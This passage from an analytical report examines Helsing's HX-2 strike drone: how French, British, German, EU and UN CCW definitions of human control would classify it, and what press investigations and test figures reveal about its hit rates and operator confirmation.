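Scherf has said that no machine in Helsing's system makes any decision, and Bordes has said that the decision to fire must remain in human hands. Either statement would rule out an attack on a tank that no human had confirmed as a target, but the German concept would not. If the ministry asked for an HX-2 that keeps hunting for targets inside a set area after losing its link, Helsing would have to refuse or contradict its executives' statements.

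Refusing could cost Helsing most of a €1.46 billion contract, because the ministry could leave it unused or give the work to Stark, whose drone the army is also buying. The concept also gives Helsing a small commercial reason to have an ethics policy, because the ministry prefers suppliers that commit to legal and ethical standards. Those standards are the ministry's own and NATO's, so a supplier gains nothing from this preference by adopting stricter ones.

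German rules also don't apply to most of the HX-2s that have flown in combat. The AI concept covers the defence ministry's own area of responsibility, and Ukraine decides how its soldiers use their drones, including those Germany pays for. Monroy reports that Germany recently pledged another 50,000 attack drones to Ukraine. For any HX-2s among them, the confirmation step depends on Helsing and Ukraine.

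Germany and Helsing could also relax their standards at the same time. Brünjes has left open an exception for a full-scale war. The ministry writes in its concept that "changes in normative preferences" during crises and conflicts must be taken into account, and that it may have to adapt its ethical principles to face an enemy who does not share German values. The company's caution and the state's rules can each make up for weaknesses in the other in peacetime, but both have left themselves room to drop the confirmation in the war for which Germany is buying these drones.

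## Human control in French, British, EU and UN positions

French and British rules, as well as German ones, could affect the HX-2, since Helsing has subsidiaries in France and Britain and both countries have tested the drone. Helsing presents itself as a European company, but there is no single European standard of human control. The French and British governments, the European Parliament and the EU's defence fund all reject weapons that nobody controls. They disagree about whether people can control a weapon just by setting its limits before launch.

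### France's two kinds of autonomous weapon

In an opinion published in April 2021, France's defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined these as weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond the limits people have set and can make lethal decisions without a commander having assessed the situation.

The committee accepted partially autonomous lethal weapons, which may identify, classify and engage targets on a commander's behalf within limits the commander sets. It attached five conditions: command, risk control, compliance with the law, competence and confidence. These require a commander to decide on the weapon's use, trained people to operate it, and testing to justify their trust in it.

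Very few weapons would fall into the rejected group. An HX-2 that lost its link and searched a set area for any tank would probably count as partially autonomous, because it would be following the rules its makers gave it and a commander would have assessed the situation before launch. Whether France should use it would then depend on the five conditions. A French commander could reasonably refuse to launch it near a village because of the risk to civilians, but the committee's basic distinction would not require a refusal.

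### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence's policy on military AI, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean real-time supervision, or control "exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters".

The second option covers weapons that no one supervises during the attack. The ministry gives the example of a warship whose defences may have to fire at hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react. The policy does not restrict the option to ships or missiles, however. A strike drone allowed to hunt tanks in a certain area for ten minutes also has operational parameters.

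The ministry also says that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons, by which it means weapons that work without context-appropriate human involvement, and does not intend to develop any. Preset parameters can count as involvement, so this statement rules out fewer weapons than it seems to.

An ethics panel advised the ministry on its principles for military AI, but the ministry notes that the panel had no part in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons. One member was Richard Moyes of Article 36, the campaign group that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". Moyes was best known for his work on lethal autonomous weapons.

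*JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive for UK Ministry of Defence staff, later set out more detailed rules for AI from early research to disposal. It combines the two phrases, calling for "meaningful human control exercised through context-appropriate human involvement".

Some of its rules would matter if Britain bought the HX-2. When an operator receives advice from AI, staff should identify other sources of information to understand how much the AI influences the decision. A reconnaissance drone over the target would be such a source, but a crew that relies on the HX-2 alone has none. Staff must also consider that more autonomy usually leaves less room for human decisions.

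If a system can't meet one of the requirements, the project team may adapt that requirement after assessing the extra risk. The directive would therefore make it hard for a British team to ignore what happens when a drone loses its communications link, but the team could still decide that the drone should keep searching for targets to attack.

British policy also requires that the ministry be able to audit either an AI system or its outputs well enough to satisfy the people responsible for the system. Helsing could meet this requirement without handing over the HX-2's encrypted code if it let the ministry test the drone thoroughly.

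### The European Parliament, the defence fund and the AI Act

The European Parliament has taken the strictest position. In a September 2018 resolution, it called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets. The word "individual" matters because a crew that tells a drone to destroy any tank in a given area has chosen the type of target and where to attack, but not the individual tank.

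The Parliament made an exception for weapons designed to defend troops, equipment and populations against fast threats such as missiles. It added that people should decide on attacks against aircraft with humans on board. This would suit Helsing's air defence system, CONTRA, quite well, because it could respond quickly to drones while a person decided about anything that might be an airliner. In January 2021 the Parliament repeated that a human must always make the decision to select a target and take lethal action. Neither resolution binds governments or companies.

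The European Defence Fund has binding rules, but they apply only to projects seeking its funding. The EU set up the fund in 2021 with about €8 billion to spend by 2027 on joint defence research and development. Its founding regulation bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selection and engagement decisions "when carrying out strikes against humans".

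Both parts of that wording are open to argument. An HX-2 normally has a radio link and a confirmation step, so human control is possible even if jamming prevents it in a particular attack. The drone also aims at vehicles, and the regulation does not specify whether hitting a tank with three people inside is a strike against humans. It should count as one, since the people die either way, but a company applying for a grant could argue otherwise. Helsing develops weapons largely with private money, so even a strict reading would only stop it from using EU grants for such a drone.

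The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies whether or not they take public money, but it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The lawmakers argued that national security is each country's responsibility and that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. The Act's requirements for human oversight, which will apply to software that ranks job applicants, will therefore not apply to military software that finds tanks. The exemption would not cover a version of Clarity that Helsing sold to a police force.

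### Ethics in the Future Combat Air System

European industry has also tried to develop its own standard. France, Germany and Spain planned the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) as a new fighter jet that would fly with drones and share data through a common network. In 2019 Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up a forum on the responsible use of new technology in FCAS, with participants from the armed forces, universities and churches. The organisers presented FCAS as the first large German defence project to have such a debate from the start. Airbus has said that responsible design could set European systems apart.

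In a white paper, the forum's members applied a checklist for trustworthy AI, written by experts for the European Commission, to planned uses of AI such as target recognition, mission planning and pilot training. They asked, for example, what a person would need to know to overrule the software. Fraunhofer also built an "ethical AI demonstrator", which lets people try a simulated mission in which AI finds and classifies enemy air defences.

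This is a useful model for Helsing, which belongs to a German consortium that won a contract in 2023 to build AI infrastructure for FCAS. Outsiders can challenge a published list of uses and risks, and a demonstrator can show whether operators notice when the software is wrong. Helsing could publish a similar assessment of the HX-2 without revealing how to jam it.

The forum is weak because it can only advise. The three governments set the requirements for FCAS, and the manufacturers answer to them. A demonstrator might show that operators miss too many errors when they have ten seconds to decide, but the forum could not make anyone give them more time. "Responsible by design" is also good marketing for a European manufacturer competing with American ones. The forum's work will deserve more credit once it has demonstrably changed a requirement.

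### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate" control

The countries that might buy from Helsing also take part in talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has held these talks since 2017.

France, Germany and five other European countries proposed a two-tier approach in 2022. States would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate all other weapons with autonomous functions. The idea appealed to many governments because they could reject "killer robots" while keeping their air defences, but deciding which weapons belong in the banned tier is difficult.

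Campaigners had wanted "meaningful human control" to mark that boundary. Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, and Moyes and the political scientist Heather Roff later wrote that such control should include reliable technology, accurate information for the user and a chance to intervene in time. The experts' drafts used a different phrase. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft would have prohibited weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement".

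That prohibition was missing a year later from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of 18 December. It described context-appropriate human judgement and control as "needed" for compliance with international law, and listed measures by which states "should" ensure it:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations
- effects that people can anticipate and control, for example through limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks
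- no significant change to the mission by the weapon itself
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself
- use only within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

An HX-2 that searched a small, empty training area for tanks could satisfy all of these even if no one confirmed the target. It could still satisfy the fourth after losing its link, if it disabled itself when its time limit expired.

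The first tier of the same draft was also weak. It prohibited weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise can't comply with international humanitarian law, but using such weapons is already illegal.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, supported a later draft, from July 2026, as a basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The other, which earlier drafts had included, would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Unlike a tank, which is always a military object, a civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning but not when it carries schoolchildren in the afternoon.

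The second addition would affect Helsing's customers. The crew near Pokrovsk hit a truck. Many army trucks are military by nature, but a civilian truck that an army has borrowed is not. Under the ICRC's rule, a person would have to make the decision to attack such a truck with an HX-2, even if the software recognised the truck perfectly.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, records the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, listing a requirement for "control and human judgment" among the agreed elements. Türkiye's delegate used the same words shortly before the adoption. Neither speaker said "context-appropriate", which suggests that the qualifier had been removed by then. The new word order may also matter, because "control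 and human judgment" could leave open who or what does the controlling, while "human judgement and control" clearly makes both human.

### Whether the new wording is looser

Critics see a steady retreat on human control in the UN talks. According to the headline of *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (Morales 2026), an article in the Spanish newspaper *Público*, the UN is defining autonomous weapons but diluting control over them. A side event during the final session, listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. Austria complained that paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had made major changes at the last minute. UNODA lists a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before the report was adopted.

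In its *Statement on Box V* (March 2026), the Stop Killer Robots campaign insisted that accountability requires meaningful human control, but it welcomed the draft's measures on training and understandable screens. Human Rights Watch judges in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report falls short of the progress made in the talks but is a good enough basis for starting negotiations.

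Supporters of the newer wording have a strong practical argument for a standard that varies with the situation, as Frank Sauer proposed for Germany. If a person had to confirm every attack, a frigate might not be able to stop thirty missiles arriving together, but a single rule loose enough for the frigate would be too loose for a drone over a town. A varying standard can allow the frigate to fire without confirmation of each attack and forbid the drone from doing so.

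The term "meaningful" is also imprecise. An operator who clicks "confirm" after two seconds has taken part in the decision, but people could disagree about whether that participation was meaningful. The word's absence from the experts' drafts therefore matters less than the loss of the November 2024 prohibition on weapons without context-appropriate control.

The bigger problem with a flexible standard is that each government may decide for itself what the standard requires. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should choose the specific forms of control themselves. According to a United Nations transcript of the September session, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Under that approach, a government under pressure in a war can decide that its situation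 requires very little control. The British and German policies already give their ministries most of this freedom.

### The 2026 description of an autonomous weapon

The experts did agree on how to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system, after years of failing to. Paragraph 25 of the final report describes it as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with deadly effect and without any action by the operator. A weapon that fits this description may still be legal, but the report's requirements for control, testing and accountability would apply to it.

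Before the adoption, In den Bosch put the group's understanding of the paragraph on record. He said that a system's capabilities matter, not its purpose or main function. He added that soldiers who pick out a particular enemy formation in advance have determined the targets themselves, but if they only name a class of targets and the system chooses within it, the system still counts as autonomous.

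For an HX-2 that has lost its link, this is the difference between re-identifying the tank its crew chose and selecting a new one. The chair's explanation does not cover a drone whose software can't determine whether a tank is the one the crew chose.

During the talks, one delegation objected to draft wording that would also have required people to determine the moment of engagement. According to another United Nations transcript, the delegation argued that people have already made the critical judgement once they have chosen a specific target. If the target is a tank, that judgement covers the tank but not any civilians who have arrived beside it since.

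Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, calls the description a mixed success in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. The final version requires them only to be "operating together", so it could cover a loose network in which one machine spots a target, another checks it and a third attacks. Sari points out that equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need the legal review required for new weapons.

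Helsing sells this kind of network. If Clarity identified a tank as a potential target, Altra assigned a drone to it and an HX-2 destroyed it without human intervention, all three could be parts of one autonomous weapon. Reviewing only the drone would miss the software that selected the target. The breadth of the description, which Sari sees as a source of uncertainty, would be an advantage here because it could bring that software into the review.

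### The HX-2 under each definition

The table applies the definitions to two versions of the HX-2. One attacks only after an operator confirms the target. The other loses its link before confirmation and picks a tank by itself within limits that its crew set.

| Definition | Autonomous weapon if it attacks only after confirmation? | Autonomous weapon if it selects a target after link loss? |
|---|---|---|
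| French ethics committee, 2021 | Partially autonomous, which is allowed under conditions | Probably still only partially autonomous |
| British policy, 2022 | Not fully autonomous, because a person is involved in real time | Not fully autonomous, if the preset limits are enough for the situation |
| European Parliament, 2018 | No | Yes |
| European Defence Fund, 2021 | No | Probably not under the exclusion, because control is normally possible and the target is a vehicle |
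| UN expert group, 2026 | Probably not, but its capabilities leave room for doubt | Yes, if it chooses from a class such as tanks |

It is unclear whether the first version fits the UN description because of the word "capable". Simon Brünjes says that the HX-2 could technically attack by itself, but that Ukraine's version does not. The drone is arguably capable of attacking alone if the function is already in its software but switched off, and probably not if Helsing would first have to write and install it. It is unclear from the chair's explanation how easy a change has to be for a weapon to count as capable.

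Under the second version, only the Parliament and the UN experts would clearly call the drone autonomous, and only the Parliament wants to ban it for that reason. France, Britain and Germany could buy it without contradicting their published positions. Germany defines lethal autonomous weapons even more narrowly than the other two. Helsing's public promise that a person makes the decision to attack therefore goes further than the stated policy of all three governments.

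### The November 2026 decision

The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Guardian*, says that more than 100 states wanted new law. Seven countries, including Austria, Belgium and Ireland but not Germany, France or Britain, pushed for negotiations on a binding treaty within a year.

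The CCW works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. An all-night session ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November without agreement to negotiate a treaty. Bot Mutiny attributes the failure to Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names both the United States and Russia. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that the diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

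They agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not be legally binding. The experts have two years to write it, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). This is some progress after 13 years of talks, since states will now work on rules rather than only discuss them. But Russia and the United States can still block any wording they oppose. The German brigade in Lithuania should have its first strike drones well before the experts finish.

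Countries that want a binding treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could require a person to confirm each target on land, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and they could later leave. Lithuania left both earlier treaties in 2025 because it feared a Russian attack.

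## What press investigations found and how Helsing replied

Governments that buy or test the HX-2 have published little about how it behaves, so much of what outsiders know comes from journalists. They obtained leaked documents and numbers on whether Helsing's drones work and what they cost, but mostly got general assurances when they asked who decides when a drone attacks. The reports on performance also matter for human control, because an operator's job differs from the one Helsing advertises when the drone lacks its target software or keeps losing its radio link.

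### The price of the HF-1

In April 2025 Bloomberg published complaints about the HF-1, the plywood drone that Helsing supplied to Ukraine before the HX-2. They came from former employees, investors and military experts, according to *Helsing (company)*. *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones*, an article on the Ukrainian defence site Militarnyi, reports that Oleksandr Karpiuk, a Ukrainian soldier, put the price at €16,700 and said that a similar drone cost no more than €2,200. It also reports that Helsing's partner Terminal Autonomy had advertised the HF-1 without Helsing's software for up to €1,800. If these figures are right, the software and Helsing's margin made up almost nine tenths of the price.

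Simon Brünjes replied for Helsing that the drone did not cost that much, but would not say what it cost. He said the German and Ukrainian defence ministries had accepted the pricing, and that drones with Helsing's software had destroyed equipment worth up to 20 times their own cost. That figure is a maximum, so it is weak evidence of what the average drone achieved.

Cost per hit is a fairer measure than cost per drone. If a €16,700 drone hits half the time, each hit costs €33,400, and a €2,200 drone would match that with one hit in about 15 flights. But buying more cheap drones doesn't help against a tank 60 kilometres away if they can't fly that far.

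Ukrainian soldiers also complained that Helsing's software worked less well than the software on much cheaper drones. But Maksym Sheremet, founder of the Kyiv drone laboratory Dronarnia, told Bloomberg that Altra had problems but was working really well at distances of up to 75 kilometres, and that Helsing updated it every week.

Karpiuk seems to have changed his mind. In July 2026, DW quoted a senior sergeant, almost certainly the same man, whose unit flies the HX-2 near Pokrovsk. He said that the HF-1 had performed poorly at first, but that Helsing had responded to criticism and the drone had then hit more than half of its targets there. He also wanted to keep working with the HX-2.

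That newer drone may not be much cheaper. Asia Business Daily's *The 'Nameless Drone Factory'*, which relays a *New York Times* report, puts the price of each drone Helsing makes for Ukraine at 30 million won, somewhat under €20,000.

### The German presentation

Bloomberg's second investigation, on 19 January 2026, was more damaging. It drew on a presentation of 20 November 2025 from the German defence ministry and on five people in Germany and Ukraine. They asked for anonymity because the information was classified, according to UNN's *Ukraine postpones new Helsing drone orders due to testing issues*. Kyiv Post summarises the main findings:

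- Only 25% of the HX-2s managed to launch when Ukraine's 14th Regiment tested them at the front.
- Both the HF-1 and the HX-2 were supposed to have AI for midcourse guidance, visual target acquisition and terminal guidance, and both lacked the components for it.
- About 40% of the HF-1s delivered were still in Ukraine's stores, which would be nearly 800 drones.
- Germany did not plan to order more until Ukraine expressed interest.

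Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed the failed launches on mechanical problems with the catapult. If they were right, the 25% figure is weak evidence of how well the drone flies, and engineers can usually repair a catapult faster than they can improve a target recognition model. Kutielieva and Balachuk report in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* that three sources also said jamming near the front cut the drones' links with their operators.

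The presentation's authority is uncertain. It came from a unit that reported to General Günter Schneider, who heads the ministry's armed forces department, and his name was on the title page. But a ministry spokeswoman, without denying anything in the presentation, said the leadership had neither reviewed nor approved it.

Helsing said it did not know the presentation and rejected many of Bloomberg's findings, including a high failure rate at take-off. A spokesperson told The Defense Post that Bloomberg's main source was "unapproved and unverified" (*Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*). The company also said that its contract had always provided for a switch from the HF-1 to the HX-2, and that the change was therefore not a response to failure.

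In a press release the same day, Helsing (2026) wrote that more than six Ukrainian units had asked to order the HX-2 and that the unit which had tested it wanted over 1,000 more. Helsing said the drone was approved for frontline use and listed in the Ukrainian army's central ordering system, and that the company was delivering several hundred a month. It also said the HX-2 had achieved hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

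Much of this is compatible with Bloomberg's report. A unit can ask for drones while its government holds off on buying them, particularly when Germany pays. The Defense Post reported that the Ukrainian army had "placed orders" for more than 1,000, but Helsing wrote "requested" in its own release. The request is still good evidence for Helsing, because soldiers who had seen three in four drones fail to launch would be unlikely to want another thousand unless they expected someone to fix the problem.

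The press release does not mention launches or the missing AI. Helsing disputed the launch rate elsewhere, but in its reported replies it did not specifically deny that the AI components were missing, which is the Bloomberg finding that matters most for human control.

### Five hits in fourteen

The conservative German daily *Die Welt* then reported on a Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry. According to the document, the HX-2 hit its target in five of 14 cases (35.7%).

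Summaries of this report give different causes for the drone's problems. Militarnyi's *WELT* attributes most of them to unstable video, a limited ability to acquire targets, and rigid touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres, rather than to Russian air defence. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* blames Russian jamming. Both could be right, because jamming is a common cause of unstable video.

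*Die Welt* also reported that many drones were not ready to fly or crashed soon after take-off. The civil-liberties group Aktion Freiheit statt Angst, in *Why does my rambling from yesterday bother me?* (2026), quotes phrases such as "defective rudder" and "unfit for flight", apparently from the same reports on the HX-2. It adds that Stark's competing drone reportedly missed its target several times in tests.

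Helsing told DW in late January that soldiers and company staff were testing the HX-2 together and that the first results were "encouraging". At the end of April, DW asked for the current hit rate and got no answer.

### Results from trials and later front-line reports

Most other published figures are far better. Kohanets and Frolova report in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* that General Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior soldier, had already rejected claims of poor performance in December 2025. He cited a hit probability above 90% in recent tests.

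The most detailed result comes from Project Flytrap 5.0, an American-led exercise at Pabradė in Lithuania from 30 April to 19 May 2026. Soldiers used jammers against the drones they were testing, and the HX-2 hit 15 targets in 17 engagements, according to an Axios account relayed in razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills* (2026) describes the other two as near-misses. Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* that a Helsing representative confirmed the Axios account.

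Reports from the front have improved too. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* describes a video by the state-owned UNITED24 Media in which soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade say about 80% of launched drones hit their targets. An industry source told Rozouvan in October 2026 that some users praise the HX-2 for hitting targets near Donetsk that drones dependent on Starlink can't reach. According to 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход*, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express warned that such claims are hard to verify independently.

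| Setting | Result | Where the figure comes from | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian front, 2025 | 25% launched | German presentation, via Bloomberg | Not published |
| Ukrainian front, 2025 | 35.7% hit | Ukrainian document, via *Die Welt* | 14 |
| German tests, 2025 | Over 90% hit | General Breuer | Not published |
| Tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya | Close to 100% hit | Helsing | Not published |
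| Exercise in Lithuania, spring 2026 | 88% hit | Axios, confirmed by Helsing | 17 |
| Ukrainian front, 59th Brigade | About 80% hit | Soldiers, in a state media video | Not published |
| Trial in Portugal, autumn 2026 | 100% hit | Helsing | Not published |
| German live-fire tests, November 2026 | Passed | German procurement office | Not published |

Nearly all the favorable figures come from Helsing, its customers or a government that wants Ukraine to receive more drones. The unfavorable figures come from officials and soldiers who had to judge whether the drone was worth ordering. That makes the unfavorable figures somewhat more credible, but they are also the oldest.

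### Why the figures don't settle the matter

Fourteen flights are too few to measure a hit rate precisely. If a drone hits five times in 14, its true hit rate could plausibly be between 13% and 65%. For 15 hits in 17, the range is 64% to 99%. A perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems when the number of shots is unknown. A drone with a true hit rate of 75% would hit ten out of ten in about one of every 18 ten-shot series.

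Small samples alone don't explain the gap. If the drone had been equally good in both places, a difference as large as the one between the 14 Ukrainian cases and the 17 in Lithuania would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. So the conditions, the drone or the way of counting must have differed, and probably all three did.

No exercise fully reproduces the front, where Russian soldiers shoot at the drone, jam it and hide from it. hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026) shows how much the defender can reduce hits. Ukraine's general staff says its forces stopped 7,225 of the 7,947 Lancet and Molniya strike drones that Russia sent in one week in autumn 2026, almost 91%. If that is correct, at most about 9% can have hit anything, even if every drone worked perfectly.

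The Bundeswehr apparently expects its loitering munitions to hit at least 25% of the time in combat, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026). The result reported in headlines as a failure would be well above that minimum.

Helsing also updates the HX-2's software constantly, so the version that flew in Lithuania in May 2026 differed from the one Ukrainians had tested in 2025. The low figures may have been accurate at the time of the tests but out of date by the time German newspapers printed them.

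Failure rates also depend on what people count. On the day DW visited the crew near Pokrovsk, the drone's motor failed to start. The drone took off on a second try, but the crew later broke off the flight. Someone counting launch attempts would record two failures, someone counting flights would record one, and someone counting engagements, as Axios's sources did in Lithuania, would record nothing. Rates for separate stages can also make the overall result look better than it is. If a quarter of drones launched and 36% of those hit, only nine in a hundred would reach their targets.

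Better evidence almost certainly exists. With 1,000 recorded missions, the margin of error would shrink to about three percentage points. Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had not yet flown often enough at the front for a fundamental assessment, but by October 2026 Rozouvan's source spoke of thousands of missions. If that is right, Helsing or the Ukrainian army could now give a reliable figure, perhaps after a delay of a few months to avoid helping the enemy.

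### What critics asked about autonomy

Critics of autonomous weapons had no comparable documents. The Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), an antimilitarist group in Tübingen, opposes German rearmament in general and would object to the HX-2 even if a person confirmed every target. In *Neue Waffen, neues Geld?*, IMI's study of German defence start-ups, Enders (2025) calls Helsing's ethical standards "nebulous". He notes that the company commits itself to a human in the loop at least for particular projects, and rightly asks how that is supposed to work once the drone has lost radio contact with its pilot. He also doubts that operators seriously question what an AI recommends.

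Enders's study relies on public sources and contains no leaked evidence about what the drones do. Its most alarming lines, including one about a new war economy in the heart of Europe, come from an AI-written press release that IMI prints in place of a summary. IMI warns readers that the quotations attributed to Enders in the press release are not his.

Several journalists and politicians put questions about human control to someone who could answer.

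| Who asked | Standpoint | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the German parliament, late 2024 | Oversight of the government | Can anyone stop an HF-1 attack once it has begun? | The government kept this secret |
| Ukrinform, July 2025 | State news agency of a country that uses the drones | Can a drone without a signal find and strike a target by itself? | Technically yes, but not in Ukraine "at this time" (Brünjes) |
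| *Der Spiegel*, early 2026 | Mainstream news magazine | Does Helsing build autonomous killing machines? | No, and no machine in its system makes any decision (Scherf) |
| Correctiv, September 2026 | Non-profit investigative newsroom | What does human control mean in practice? | The defence ministry gave two examples and no general rule |

Ukrinform's reporter got the most useful answer by asking the narrowest question, which was what the drone does after losing its signal. That is harder to evade than a question about a "killing machine", which is easy to deny because nobody has defined the term. Brünjes answered the reporter in the same month that Enders published his answer.

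Other critics focused mainly on the state. In December 2025, CORRECTIV used secret defence ministry papers in *The New German War Machine* to describe how Germany plans to rebuild its army, and asked whether the country was prepared for the consequences. In February 2026, the left-leaning daily taz objected that large orders were going to two start-ups whose drones were still unproven. That complaint is mostly about public money, and Helsing could answer it by showing that its drones reliably hit their targets.

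IMI's Pflüger argued in 2026 that this would not be enough. He accepts that malfunctions are a reason not to buy the drones, but he objects more to Helsing and Stark testing them in a real war with their own staff present. His objection seems weak when applied to Ukraine's choice. Its army asked for these weapons to resist an invasion, and it would be odd to send it only drones that had never been used near a front.

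The risk to crews strengthens Pflüger's point. Near Pokrovsk, two soldiers had to repeat the launch in the open, with a detector on a tree to warn them of Russian drones. Users bear part of the risk of discovering that a weapon is unreliable, so a company with ethics at its core owes them honest figures about failures as well as hits.

### What missing software meant for the operator

If Ukraine's HX-2s had worked as advertised, a person would have confirmed a target and the drone would have carried out the rest of the attack. The German presentation describes a much less autonomous weapon. Without midcourse guidance, the crew has to navigate. Without visual target acquisition, the pilot has to find the target in the video, and without terminal guidance, the pilot has to steer the drone into it by hand.

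Such a pilot is always in the loop and can turn away from a bus as long as the link lasts. If the presentation is right, operators in 2025 had more control over the attack than Helsing's marketing implied. That control was not necessarily better, because a pilot struggling with rigid touch controls and a flickering picture may fly into the wrong vehicle and has little attention left for people nearby.

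The missing parts also cast doubt on the best example of Helsing's restraint. In July 2025, Brünjes gave ethical reasons for leaving an autonomous attack mode out of Ukraine's drones. Four months later, according to the presentation, the drones lacked the parts that such a mode would need. Helsing may have meant what it said about ethics, but it gave up little by leaving the mode out if the mode wasn't ready.

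Helsing or Ukraine may have left out target acquisition on purpose, since one account of the July briefing said that Ukraine would not use target recognition. But that can't explain why terminal guidance was missing. Terminal guidance steers the weapon onto a tank that a person has already chosen, which raises few ethical objections, and Helsing had promised it.

By March 2026 the crew near Pokrovsk had an HX-2 that selected a target, waited for the pilot to confirm it and then flew on by itself. If those parts really were missing in November, Helsing added them within about four months, and the pilot's job changed, without any public announcement, from steering the drone to approving its choice of target. An ethics text or a parliamentary answer about such a weapon can therefore be out of date within months.

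### How complaints about performance encourage autonomy

According to Militarnyi, Helsing replied to the 2025 criticism partly by saying it knew of cases in which drones with its software had destroyed equipment after the video link failed, because the drone itself had locked onto the target and hit it. Helsing presented these cases as proof of quality.

The detail also seems to conflict with the presentation, which found no such AI in the HF-1. Different batches or software versions could explain the discrepancy. For human control, it matters more whether the pilot had confirmed the target before the picture vanished, and Helsing's reported words are consistent with either possibility.

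Published accounts of the Lithuanian result also don't say when a soldier confirmed each target. They report only that the drone hit 15 times under jamming. Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, praised its ability to find and track targets with onboard vision while jammed. Either the radio link held, in which case the jamming was probably milder than at the front, or the link failed and the drone carried on. If the link failed, it matters when the soldier confirmed each target.

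Newspaper reports that jamming makes the drone miss therefore push Helsing towards autonomy, since the obvious answer is a drone that doesn't need its operator. IMI's Marischka sees armies already moving this way. Helsing sold the HX-2 on that promise from the start. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Helsing Is Now Making Attack Drones For Europe* (2024) described a drone that could navigate without a pilot's instructions or satellite positioning.

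A better radio would also help against jamming, and Helsing appears to have worked on one. 24 Канал reports that the HX-2 has its own protected control channel, whose characteristics Helsing keeps secret, and that soldiers say it resists Russian jamming well. If the link holds, the pilot can look at the target before the drone attacks. Of the ways to raise the hit rate, this is the one that strengthens human control, and it deserves more attention from critics than it gets.

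### Hit rates and precision

Helsing's people argue that AI makes strikes more precise, but nine drones in 14 reportedly missed their targets, which weakens that claim. A drone that misses comes down somewhere else, possibly with several kilograms of explosive on board, and can kill someone if it lands in a village.

A low hit rate also gives operators more to check. At the 25% hit rate the Bundeswehr apparently expects, an army needs about eight drones for a 90% chance of hitting one tank, assuming each drone's chances are independent. Operators then have to judge up to eight times whether the tank is still there and whether civilians have arrived.

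A hit rate measures how often the drone strikes the object it aimed at, so even a perfect one would not prove that the drone attacks the right targets. If the software labels a tractor as a tank and the drone hits it, a careless count would include that as a hit. The pilot said the HX-2 can't tell whether a target is already destroyed, which is a failure of this kind, and a range trial with undamaged targets would not reveal it.

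Journalists have mostly asked whether the HX-2 hits its targets. Neither Helsing nor any of its customers has published figures on how often the drone's software picks the wrong object, or how many of those errors operators catch.

### What changed after the reports

The wording of Helsing's ethics text was unchanged in March 2026, after the Bloomberg and *Welt* investigations, and it still contained no answer to the question Enders had asked.

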